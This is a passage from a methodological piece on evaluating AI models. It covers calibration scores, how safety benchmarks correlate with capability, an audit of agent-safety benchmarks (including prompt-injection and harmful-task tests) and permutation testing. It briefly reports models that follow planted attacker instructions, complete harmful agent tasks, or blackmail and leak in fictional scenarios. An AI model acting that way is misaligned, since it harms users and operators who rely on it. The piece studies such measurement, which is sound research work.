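One of the nine evaluations, AA-Briefcase, produces Elo ratings from comparisons between models, and these ratings can shift when new models are added. According to Raschka, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in a model's official total. A new model therefore can't change older models' totals the way model S did in the min-max example.

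Comparisons over time are less reliable because the index changes. Version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks and replaced three that the best models had largely mastered, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. GPT-5.2 led that version with 51. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 and that new grading models had raised scores slightly. Treating 51, 60 and 63 as a trend would mix improvements in models with changes to the tests and graders. To separate them, an evaluator has to score the same models under both the old and the new version.

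## Safety scores that include a capability component

Some safety scores improve when a model gets more questions right or makes fewer formatting errors, even if its behaviour is no safer. Across a group of models, such a score correlates with general capability partly because of how evaluators calculate it. Other scores make weak models look safe because those models fail at harmful tasks.

### The Brier score

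A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Answers given with 70% confidence, for instance, should be right about 70% of the time. Evaluators often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

Suppose one model gets 60% of its answers right and always says it is 60% sure, while another gets 90% right and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

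0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

The whole difference comes from accuracy. To see how accuracy enters the score in general, group the answers by stated confidence. Let p be the confidence in a group, q the share of the group's answers that are right, w the group's share of all answers, and a the overall accuracy. The average squared error within a group is

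q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows, the average of q(1 − q) over all groups equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of q between groups. This gives

Brier score = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between groups, and higher is better because it means the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

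For example, a model might give 90% confidence on half the questions and get 90% of those right. On the other half, it might give 50% confidence and get 50% right. Its reliability is 0, its resolution 0.04 and its uncertainty 0.21, so its Brier score is 0.17.

In weather forecasting, where the score originated, forecasters who predict the same days face the same weather, so the uncertainty term is equal for all of them and can't change their ranking. But when a model rates its own answers, the outcome is whether those answers are right, so the term differs from model to model.

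ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare the calibration of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always says 25%. This is a strange standard, since a model that was right half the time and knew it would score 0.25 and also fail. A fairer comparison is with the model's own uncertainty term, the score it would get by always stating its true accuracy:

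| | Accuracy | Brier score | Uncertainty term | Improvement on the uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |
| Random guesser who says 25% | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.000 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score because Opus 4.6's better confidence ratings offset Gemini's higher accuracy. Opus 4.1 scores slightly worse than the random guesser, even though its confidence ratings, unlike the guesser's, carry information. Flash-Lite's poor score comes mostly from real overconfidence, which its low accuracy can't explain.

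Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and a better Brier score is 0.91. Subtracting the uncertainty term from the Brier score reduces the correlation to about 0.6. A good part of the correlation therefore comes from the formula, but more accurate models also tended to rate their confidence better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially", partly because the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. This is weak evidence because the top two models tied to three decimal places.

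### Calibration error

An alternative is expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. It is similar to the reliability term but does not square the gaps, and it is zero for both perfectly calibrated models above.

A model can get a perfect ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that always stating the overall accuracy pushes ECE towards zero. A model that gives 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The Brier score accounts for this separation through its resolution term. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates. Reporting reliability and resolution separately,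 as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does for models' assessments of their own abilities, keeps this information and leaves out the Brier score's uncertainty term.

ECE can also vary with accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If q is higher than the model's accuracy a, then

ECE = q − a

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

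Two models that always report 95% confidence would have an ECE of 0.35 at 60% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. The second model's stated confidence is closer to its accuracy, which matters to users, but the difference doesn't show that its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. In the ConfidenceBench results, better ECE has a rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy.

Yang and colleagues try to remove this effect by comparing models at matched accuracy. One method gives the stronger model's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its accuracy equals the weaker model's. Another keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Matching changed which model appeared better calibrated in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, and in up to 65% of comparisons between models with and without extended thinking, depending on the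 method and setting.

These reversals don't show how often the original ranking was wrong, because matching can create miscalibration. With the two perfectly calibrated models, reweighting the stronger one down to 60% accuracy makes it look overconfident by 30 points, so the weaker one ranks higher. If their errors are independent, both are right on 93% of the questions the second method keeps. The weaker model then looks underconfident by 33 points, so the stronger one ranks higher.

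### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how strongly scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They first standardised the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component, the weighted sum of these results that varies most between models. For the 26 chat models, this component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and the benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the component would be a plain average and would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variance. The capability score was therefore probably close to an average.

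Next, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with higher values meaning safer. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension and science questions used in research on supervising stronger models (QuALITY, GPQA) | 0.89, 0.78 |
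| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Matching human preferences (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Social bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards (three attacks) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

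Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were highly correlated with capability. They argue that developers could raise such scores just by training larger models, and that intuition doesn't reliably identify which benchmarks have this problem.

Some of these correlations follow almost directly from the scoring. GPQA measures accuracy on graduate-level science questions, so a positive correlation is hardly surprising. WMDP measures accuracy on hazardous questions, but its score is reversed so that lower accuracy is better. If knowledgeable models know more about most subjects, including dangerous ones, a negative correlation is also predictable. The results for sycophancy and jailbreaks are more informative because those scores do not obviously require more capable models to do worse.

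The effect of a metric's formula was clearest in calibration. The Brier score had a correlation with accuracy of 0.955 across language models and 0.985 across image classifiers, while root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the reliability term, had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.15. Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the Brier score into calibration error and a "refinement" term, the average of q(1 − q), which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) calls this term "sharpness" and shows that it equals uncertainty minus resolution.

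They accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but call it highly misleading across models and recommend calibration error instead. Their criticism of the Brier score holds up well. The low correlation they found for calibration error seems to depend on the models and on how researchers obtain the models' confidence, since the correlation in ConfidenceBench is 0.81.

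### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined whether a developer choosing a model could use one agent safety benchmark's score in place of another's. They studied four benchmarks, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Safety score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe | F1 | 21 |
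| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains an attacker's instructions | Share of valid outputs that resist the attack | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives requests for harmful tasks with several steps | One minus the average share of each task completed | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated office where attackers have planted instructions | Share of attacks resisted | 5 |

Every model was also run on the same questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and GPQA. For the 21 models with results on both tests, the capability score was the average of the two standardised results.

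R-Judge's F1 score gives a high mark to a constant policy. Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. Like a monitor that flags every run, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its score is

F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe (π = 0.527), so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy had already proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive.

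F1 can also hide large differences between real models. The reasoning model o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702, barely above the constant policy. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of them, but its published results imply an F1 of about 0.70 as well, because it labelled almost every record unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity (the share of safe records recognised), separates the two models clearly. It is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, compared with 0.50 for the constant policy.

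The choice of metric also determines how strongly R-Judge appears to depend on capability. These are the rank correlations across 20 models:

| R-Judge metric | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the definitions, since F1 and balanced accuracy include recall, whereas specificity does not. That explains only part of it, because balanced accuracy follows MMLU more closely than either recall or specificity does. Across the 18 models with published figures, recall and specificity have a correlation of about −0.67. Some models call nearly every record unsafe, which raises recall and lowers specificity, while others rarely do, which has the opposite effect. Averaging the two cancels much of this difference, so balanced accuracy mostly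 reflects how well a model distinguishes safe records from unsafe ones.

The +0.71 is therefore probably not spurious. Judging a record takes careful reading and reasoning, and models that do well on MMLU tend to be good at it. A model that called every record safe would have perfect specificity, so specificity's low correlation with MMLU is not a good reason to choose it as the purest measure of safety.

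### Invalid outputs and failed attacks

InjecAgent's robustness score is a conditional rate, like the hallucination rates that leave out questions a model answered correctly. It excludes outputs that the scoring program can't read as valid. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 100% for o3-mini, and it had a correlation of +0.55 with capability. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated each score with every invalid output counted as a successful attack, and again with every one counted as safe:

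| Model | Valid outputs, out of 300 | Robustness on valid outputs | Invalid counted as attacks | Invalid counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 194 | 59.8% | 38.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 297 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

If invalid outputs count as safe, Llama-3.1-8B overtakes Gemini-2.5-Flash, mostly because it so often fails to give a usable response. If they count as attacks, models lose points for poor formatting as though it were a security failure. Excluding them avoids both problems, but each model's score then covers a different set of cases. The choice had little effect on the audit's broader conclusions, but it matters a lot to anyone considering one of the weaker models.

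AgentHarm also favors less capable models, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Suppose two models each attempt 60% of harmful tasks and refuse the rest. If one completes 90% of each task it attempts and the other completes 30%, their safety scores are 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 and 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The weaker model scores much higher even though both are equally willing to cause harm. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score (0.89) of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, but the score alone doesn't show how much of that came from refusals.

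A safety score that includes a capability component may be the right one for someone who wants to know how much harm a model would do today, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the same model had better tools or further training.

### A trade-off that came from sampling

Early in the audit, models that were good at recognising safe records in R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm. The rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 with seven models, but +0.02 with 18.

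This trade-off is probably due to the small sample. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Unrelated, normally distributed scores would produce correlations that strong about as often in samples of seven. The arithmetic of the scores didn't create the trade-off, because the two scores come from separate tests and share no component.

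The correlation between specificity and MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. The +0.02 correlation across 18 models is still very uncertain. It ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models are left out at a time.

### Capability as a cause of safer behaviour

A safety score can be valid even if it correlates with capability, because capability may cause safer behaviour. A model has to understand what a request would lead to before it can recognise a disguised attempt to make a weapon. Suppose each extra point of capability helps models refuse another 4% of dangerous requests. A researcher who adjusted the refusal rates for capability would find no differences between the models, even though the more capable ones refused many more dangerous requests.

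Ren and colleagues partly accept this. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of their paper, they write that some safety properties improve with scale, and that the ideal is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If developers managed this, benchmarks for those properties would correlate highly with capability and fail the test in *Safetywashing*. The test therefore can't determine whether a safer score means safer behaviour. It is best suited to deciding where safety research is most needed, since problems that shrink as models improve may need less dedicated work.

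Capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design. Adjusting for capability would hide this difference too.

In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the relationship between safety and capability scores depended on the benchmark. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same safety topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, that correlation with capability was negative. Tests of refusal and over-refusal showed a different pattern. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at accepting harmless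 ones, and the two kinds of test needed separate explanations.

BBQ is a bias benchmark that developers often report. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must choose which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This suggests that improvements in BBQ accuracy may reflect better reasoning more than reduced bias.

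### Telling the two apart

The wrong answers on BBQ provide evidence of whether a higher score reflects better reasoning or less bias. A model that guesses carelessly should choose the man and the woman about equally often, while a biased one should favour the stereotype. If more capable models make fewer errors but those errors lean just as far towards the stereotype, the gain in accuracy comes from reasoning. If the errors also become more balanced, capability may be reducing bias.

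AgentHarm's score could be separated in the same way, by recording whether the model refused or tried and failed. Wang and colleagues did this indirectly. After they adjusted for capability, AgentHarm safety correlated at +0.72 with safety on a separate set of jailbreak prompts. When they replaced the AgentHarm score with the models' refusal rate on its tasks, the correlation was still +0.67, so failed attempts explain little of this relationship. However, both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is little evidence about other kinds of safety.

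Changing the capability of a single model is a more direct test, because the developer's safety training stays the same. In ConfidenceBench, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117. Its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 76.6%, which reduces the uncertainty term by 0.009. The other 0.015 would have to come from better confidence ratings, as expected if capability really improves calibration. But the low-effort score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.016, so this comparison needs many more runs. The reverse experiment compares two versions of a model that have the same capability and differ only in safety training, so capability can't explain a difference in their safety scores.

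Comparisons within developers offer weaker evidence, but they are easier to make. Wang and colleagues extended part of their audit to 41 models and calculated the correlation between capability and two safety results for each developer with at least four models:

| Developer (number of models) | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (5) | +0.80 | −0.90 |
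| Anthropic (5) | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI (8) | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Meta (4) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google (4) | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Mistral (4) | −0.40 | −1.00 |

The correlations differ in sign between developers, which shouldn't happen if either the scoring formula or capability alone determined these results. However, each correlation is very uncertain. With four models, for instance, a perfect −1.00 has a one in 24 chance of appearing at random. The differences between individual models are stronger evidence. Three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of their decisions, respectively.

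## Testing a composite against its components

Anyone who has the component scores can test whether a pattern in a composite comes from its formula. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the formula in raw counts, such as numbers of correct answers, to find any shared term.
2. Report each component with its own uncertainty.
3. Work out what each component would be under random guessing, a constant policy and a control condition.
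4. Shuffle one raw component among the models, rebuild the composite and recalculate the claimed statistic. The results of many shuffles form the null distribution.
5. Fit a regression that predicts the numerator and includes the denominator as a separate predictor.
6. Repeat the analysis with another defensible formula.

Steps 2 and 3 make up component-wise baselining, a descriptive label rather than the name of an established method. Steps 4 and 5 are more familiar. Zhao's reshuffling of six scores in *GRADE* is an example of step 4, and step 5 follows Kronmal's advice to keep ratios out of regressions.

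### Four models under attack

Suppose an evaluator asks four models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The evaluator then repeats the test with misleading text added to every question, and divides the score under attack by the original, or clean, score. Call the result retention:

| Model | Clean score | Score under attack | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 0.82 |
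| 2 | 60% | 39% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 70% | 39% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 0.51 |

The correlation between the two raw scores is 0, but retention has a correlation of −0.96 with the clean score, which makes better models seem more fragile.

In counts, model 1's retention is 82/100. The number of questions cancels out, but the two axes still share the clean score, which is the denominator of retention on one and is plotted directly on the other. The name "retention" is also imprecise, because the 82 right answers under attack may include some to questions that the model first got wrong. If model 1 kept 70 of its original 100 right answers and guessed another 12 correctly, it lost 30% of those 100 under attack, although its retention of 0.82 suggests 18%.

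A score of about 40% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the two-point differences between scores under attack could easily be noise. The 30-point range of clean scores is much too wide to be noise. A confidence interval for retention should allow for error in both scores, as Fieller's does.

Guessing scores about 25% on both tests, and always picking A does too if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. Both policies therefore have a retention of about 1.0, which is better than any of the four models. Similarly, the rule that labelled every record "unsafe" beat several real models on R-Judge. As a control, the evaluator could add neutral text of the same length. If all four models then scored 45%, the presence of extra text would account for most of each model's drop, and its misleading content would account for only four to six points.

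The fourth step is to shuffle the scores under attack. Two models scored 41% and two scored 39%, so there are six distinct arrangements:

| Scores under attack, models 1 to 4 | Correlation with clean score | Correlation of retention with clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 41, 39, 39, 41 (observed) | 0.00 | −0.964 |
| 41, 39, 41, 39 | −0.45 | −0.981 |
| 39, 41, 39, 41 | +0.45 | −0.985 |
| 39, 39, 41, 41 | +0.89 | −0.986 |
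| 41, 41, 39, 39 | −0.89 | −0.990 |
| 39, 41, 41, 39 | 0.00 | −1.000 |

Every arrangement gives a correlation between −0.96 and −1.00, even the one in which better models do better under attack. This happens because the scores under attack are so similar that retention is always close to 40 divided by the clean score. The observed correlation is the weakest of the six, so it gives no evidence that clean scores and scores under attack are related.

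Williams, Lamont and He (2022), in *Dealing with ‘the spectre of "spurious" correlations'*, recommend subtracting the correlation that random data produce from the observed one. The correlations for the six arrangements average −0.98, so subtracting leaves +0.02. This difference is a convenient summary, but its size is hard to interpret because correlations this close to −1 have little room to differ.

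The regression in step 5 is most useful when the claim involves a third variable. Suppose models 1 and 2 had a new defence against such attacks. Models with and without the defence both average 40% under attack, and a regression that predicts the score under attack from the clean score and the defence gives both predictors a coefficient of zero. Yet the defence seems to work if judged by retention, which averages 0.74 for models 1 and 2 and 0.53 for the other two.

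For step 6, the evaluator might use the drop in percentage points, which is 9, 21, 31 and 39. It has a correlation of +0.996 with the clean score and appears to confirm that better models are more fragile. However, this formula also contains the clean score, and all six arrangements give at least +0.996. A second formula is a weak check if it has the same shared term as the first. (Changing the weights of an index is a different test, which shows whether a ranking depends on them.)

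The evaluator can also calculate how much each component contributes to a change. Models 1 and 4 have the same score under attack, so the whole gap between their retentions comes from their clean scores. If both factors of a product change, from b₁ and g₁ to b₂ and g₂, then

b₂g₂ − b₁g₁ = (b₂ − b₁)g₂ + b₁(g₂ − g₁)

*Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) uses this identity to separate two causes of a change in benchmark results. In the monitor example, the true positive rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while the true negative rate rose from 0.6 to 0.9. The product stayed at 0.54 because a loss of 0.27 cancelled an equal gain. An equally valid version of the identity uses g₁ in the first term and b₂ in the second, which makes the loss and the gain 0.18 each. The split depends on which component the evaluator changes first, so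 it is best to report both versions, as that paper does.

### Two meanings of "no relation"

Shuffling tests the null hypothesis that scores under attack are unrelated to clean scores, which is often unrealistic. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* proposes a different null hypothesis for repeated measurements, that the average percentage change is the same at every baseline. The two measurements should then have equal coefficients of variation. If ρ is the correlation between them, the formula for gains then gives an expected correlation of −√((1 − ρ)/2) between the ratio and the baseline.

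The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, surgeons treated 47 deep pockets in patients' gums. The percentage reduction in depth had a correlation of +0.354 with the original depth, significantly above zero, so the treatment seemed to work best on the deepest pockets. The depths before and after treatment had a correlation of 0.207. Given that value and equal coefficients of variation, the formula gives an expected correlation of +0.63 for the percentage reduction (positive because a reduction is one minus the ratio). The observed correlation is significantly lower, which suggests that deeper pockets had a smaller percentage reduction.

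The coefficient of variation across the four models is 0.17 for clean scores and 0.025 for scores under attack, so the models did not keep equal shares of their clean scores. The better models kept a smaller share because the attack left all four at about 40%, but they did not do worse under attack. An evaluator should state the null hypothesis in words, because "fragile" could mean either keeping a smaller share of the clean score or doing worse under attack.

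Biologists have also disagreed about how to read the null distribution. One hypothesis holds that animals with a high tolerance for heat are less able to increase it further. Researchers test it by measuring tolerance before and after exposure to heat, then correlating the gain with the first measurement. Some had tested only whether this correlation was more negative than shuffled data would produce. Santos and Fontanari (2025), in *On testing the tolerance-plasticity trade-off hypothesis as the change of thermal tolerance*, show that this one-sided test misses any trade-off in which the two measurements are positively correlated. In their simulation of 200 animals, the two measurements have a correlation of 0.6. Their formula gives an expected correlation of −0.71 between gain and baseline, which is less negative than the −0.82 expected under the null. They recommend a two-sided test, and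 count a negative correlation as support for a trade-off if it differs from the null in either direction.

The two-sided test is sensible, but that rule for interpreting it is too lenient. In the earlier example, a prompt improved every model by exactly 10 points, and measurement noise gave a correlation of −0.5 between gain and baseline. The null is −0.71. With 200 models, the difference would be significant and would count as a trade-off under the rule, even though every model's true gain was the same. Rejecting the null in this direction shows only that the scores before and after the change are positively correlated.

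An evaluator can remove the correlation caused by noise by running the baseline test twice, with fresh questions each time. The evaluator uses the first score to calculate the gain and compares the gain with the second score. In the 10-point example, the expected correlation is then zero, because the gain and the baseline score no longer share the same random error. A second baseline test would not remove the pattern in the four-model example, where most of the variation in the clean scores is real.

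### What to shuffle

A shuffle test is valid only if, with no relation between the scores, any model could have had any of them. Models from the same family often violate this condition because they share training data and methods. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests across 21 models whether several interpretability measures are associated with transfer between languages. One measure has a rank correlation of 0.839 with transfer. Shuffling transfer scores among all the models gives a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling them only within model families gives 0.405. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect differences between families. The stricter test has little power because the families are small, but another measure, with a correlation of 0.901, remained significant under it (p = 0.014).

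Items can belong to groups too. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for situations where some errors do more harm than others, compares human and AI judges' ratings of how serious the consequences of errors are. It shuffles the AI ratings only among records with the same source and answerability label. None of 9,999 shuffles matched the observed rank correlation, so the p-value is (0 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.0001. The added 1 counts the observed arrangement as one possibility, which prevents a p-value of zero. Differences between the groups therefore don't fully explain the agreement between the human and AI judges.

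Scores that rise over time need a different approach. Two unrelated benchmarks may both show higher scores with each new release. Shuffling one set of scores removes its trend, so the observed correlation looks unusually strong compared with the shuffled ones. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies this problem using series where each value equals the previous one plus a random step. For these series, an ordinary shuffle test is miscalibrated when applied to the values but valid when applied to the steps. An evaluator comparing two benchmarks over time could therefore start with the changes between releases, although even those may not be independent.

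Some shuffles create impossible data. If one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another answers 30% wrongly, swapping their wrong shares would give the first model answers to 120% of its questions. One solution is to shuffle the share of wrong answers among the questions each model doesn't answer correctly, then recalculate the wrong and abstained shares from that. This assumes that a model's tendency to guess is more basic than its number of wrong answers.

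The shuffled analysis should also repeat every choice the evaluator made in the original. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and subtracts the score of a baseline that captures nuisance differences between the two sets of text. The test statistic is the largest difference in any layer. For each shuffle of the labels, it recalculates both scores in every layer and again takes the largest difference. If it used only the layer that did best with the real labels, the null distribution would not account for the search across layers.

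A whole testing procedure can be checked by running it on data with no real differences. *Measured or Real?* (2026) randomly swaps models' results on each question of four benchmarks, which makes all the models equal on average. Its procedure found at least one difference in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffled datasets, depending on the benchmark. The target was 5%, and the error on these estimates was 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the procedure worked roughly as intended.

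### When the null is not zero

In *One pool, many targets*, Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026) report a difference that looked real until they compared it with shuffled data. They studied gene silencing, but the same problem can occur when AI evaluators pool results from several benchmarks. They tested two ways of predicting how strongly small RNA molecules suppress genes other than their intended targets. The simpler method scores each gene independently, while the other accounts for genes competing for a limited supply of the silencing machinery.

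Across 34,676 pairs of RNA molecules and genes, the competition method correlated with measured activity at −0.0746 and the simpler method at −0.0530. The correlation should be negative because silencing lowers activity. The difference of −0.0216 favoured the competition method, and its 95% interval (−0.0337 to −0.0051) excluded zero.

Khodagholi and Yousefi then shuffled the measurements within each of the 24 RNA molecules, using the same shuffle for both methods. The average gap in the shuffled data was −0.0242, slightly larger than the real one. Some molecules had both higher predictions and stronger measured effects overall. Shuffling within molecules preserves those differences, which strengthened the competition method's correlation more than the simpler method's. After subtracting each method's own null, the correlations were −0.0540 for the competition method and −0.0567 for the simpler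 one, a small difference in the simpler method's favour.

The interval had not revealed the problem because it described the uncertainty of the raw gap, and zero was the wrong value to compare it with. Khodagholi and Yousefi had also set a minimum difference worth reporting, equal to one standard error of the competition method's correlation. The adjusted gap did not reach that minimum at any of the six settings they tried.

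*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses a similar null to evaluate language models. It keeps the relation between each model's confidence and its own correctness, but randomises which items match between models. The mean of the null distribution is the sum of the models' own covariances between confidence and correctness. The observed value is significantly below this mean, which a comparison with zero could have missed.

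Failing to centre the data can also hide real effects. Some tests randomly flip the signs of the score differences between two systems. If an automatic metric consistently scores one system higher, its differences are not centred on zero, and flipping their signs adds irrelevant variation. In simulations, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) shows that this can make a test combining human and automatic scores overly conservative. Subtracting the automatic metric's mean difference first keeps the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%.

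### Control tasks

A control task keeps the evaluation method but removes the property it is supposed to measure. John Hewitt and Percy Liang popularised the idea for probes in 2019 by giving each word a random label and training a probe to predict it. A probe that does well on this task may have memorised the labels, so its success on a real grammar task is weaker evidence of what the language model represents.

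The same check works for composites. Suppose a score for faithful reasoning averages 0.70 on ordinary questions. The evaluator could also compute it on a control task where the answers were assigned at random, so no reasoning could lead to them. If the score averaged 0.55 there, most of the 0.70 could come from the method, and 0.55 would be a better reference point than zero. The evaluator should also compare the components on both tasks. For example, a model may change its answer less often on the control task because it tends to pick a certain letter, which would affect the score for a different reason.

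Subtracting a control score creates a new composite. If the control varies widely between models, the difference may mostly rank them by their control scores, as the gains in *GRADE* ranked the corpora by their baselines. Publishing both scores lets readers check for this.

### Limits of the procedure

A permutation test has very little power when there are few models. Four different scores have 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't be below 1/24, or 4.2%. With the six distinct arrangements in the worked example, it can't be below 17%. Even with ten models, a correlation between two raw scores has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. An evaluator would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. If a composite's correlation fails the test, it is not good evidence of a relation, but a relation may still exist.

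Publishing every component makes selective reading easier. If an evaluator tests ten independent components that have no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A developer can also advertise the component on which its model does best. Naming the main comparison in advance and correcting for the number of tests both help. *Excess Separability* recommends such a correction when researchers audit several models or benchmarks.

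The most serious risk is that an adjustment removes part of what the score was meant to measure. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied residualisation, which predicts a score from surface features such as length and subtracts the prediction. They began with a case where they could control those features. For each of 353 programming problems, they made a correct and a buggy solution, each with and without comments. Running the code showed which versions were correct, and the comments couldn't affect the result.

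A reward model, which scores answers according to learned human preferences, scored a correct solution without comments above a buggy one with comments 50.7% of the time. When the correct solution had the comments instead, it scored higher 61.5% of the time. After residualisation, the first rate rose to 58.6% and the second fell to 55.0%. The effect of comments on the score fell by about 0.12, while the average margins between correct and buggy code changed by less than 0.01. This is good evidence that the adjustment reduced a bias without removing information about correctness.

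Even here, the choice of adjustment mattered. Correcting for length alone increased the effect of adding explanatory comments to correct code from +0.08 to +0.62. The full correction did not carry over reliably to other comment styles. It overcorrected for one style, reduced the effect of another and amplified that of a third.

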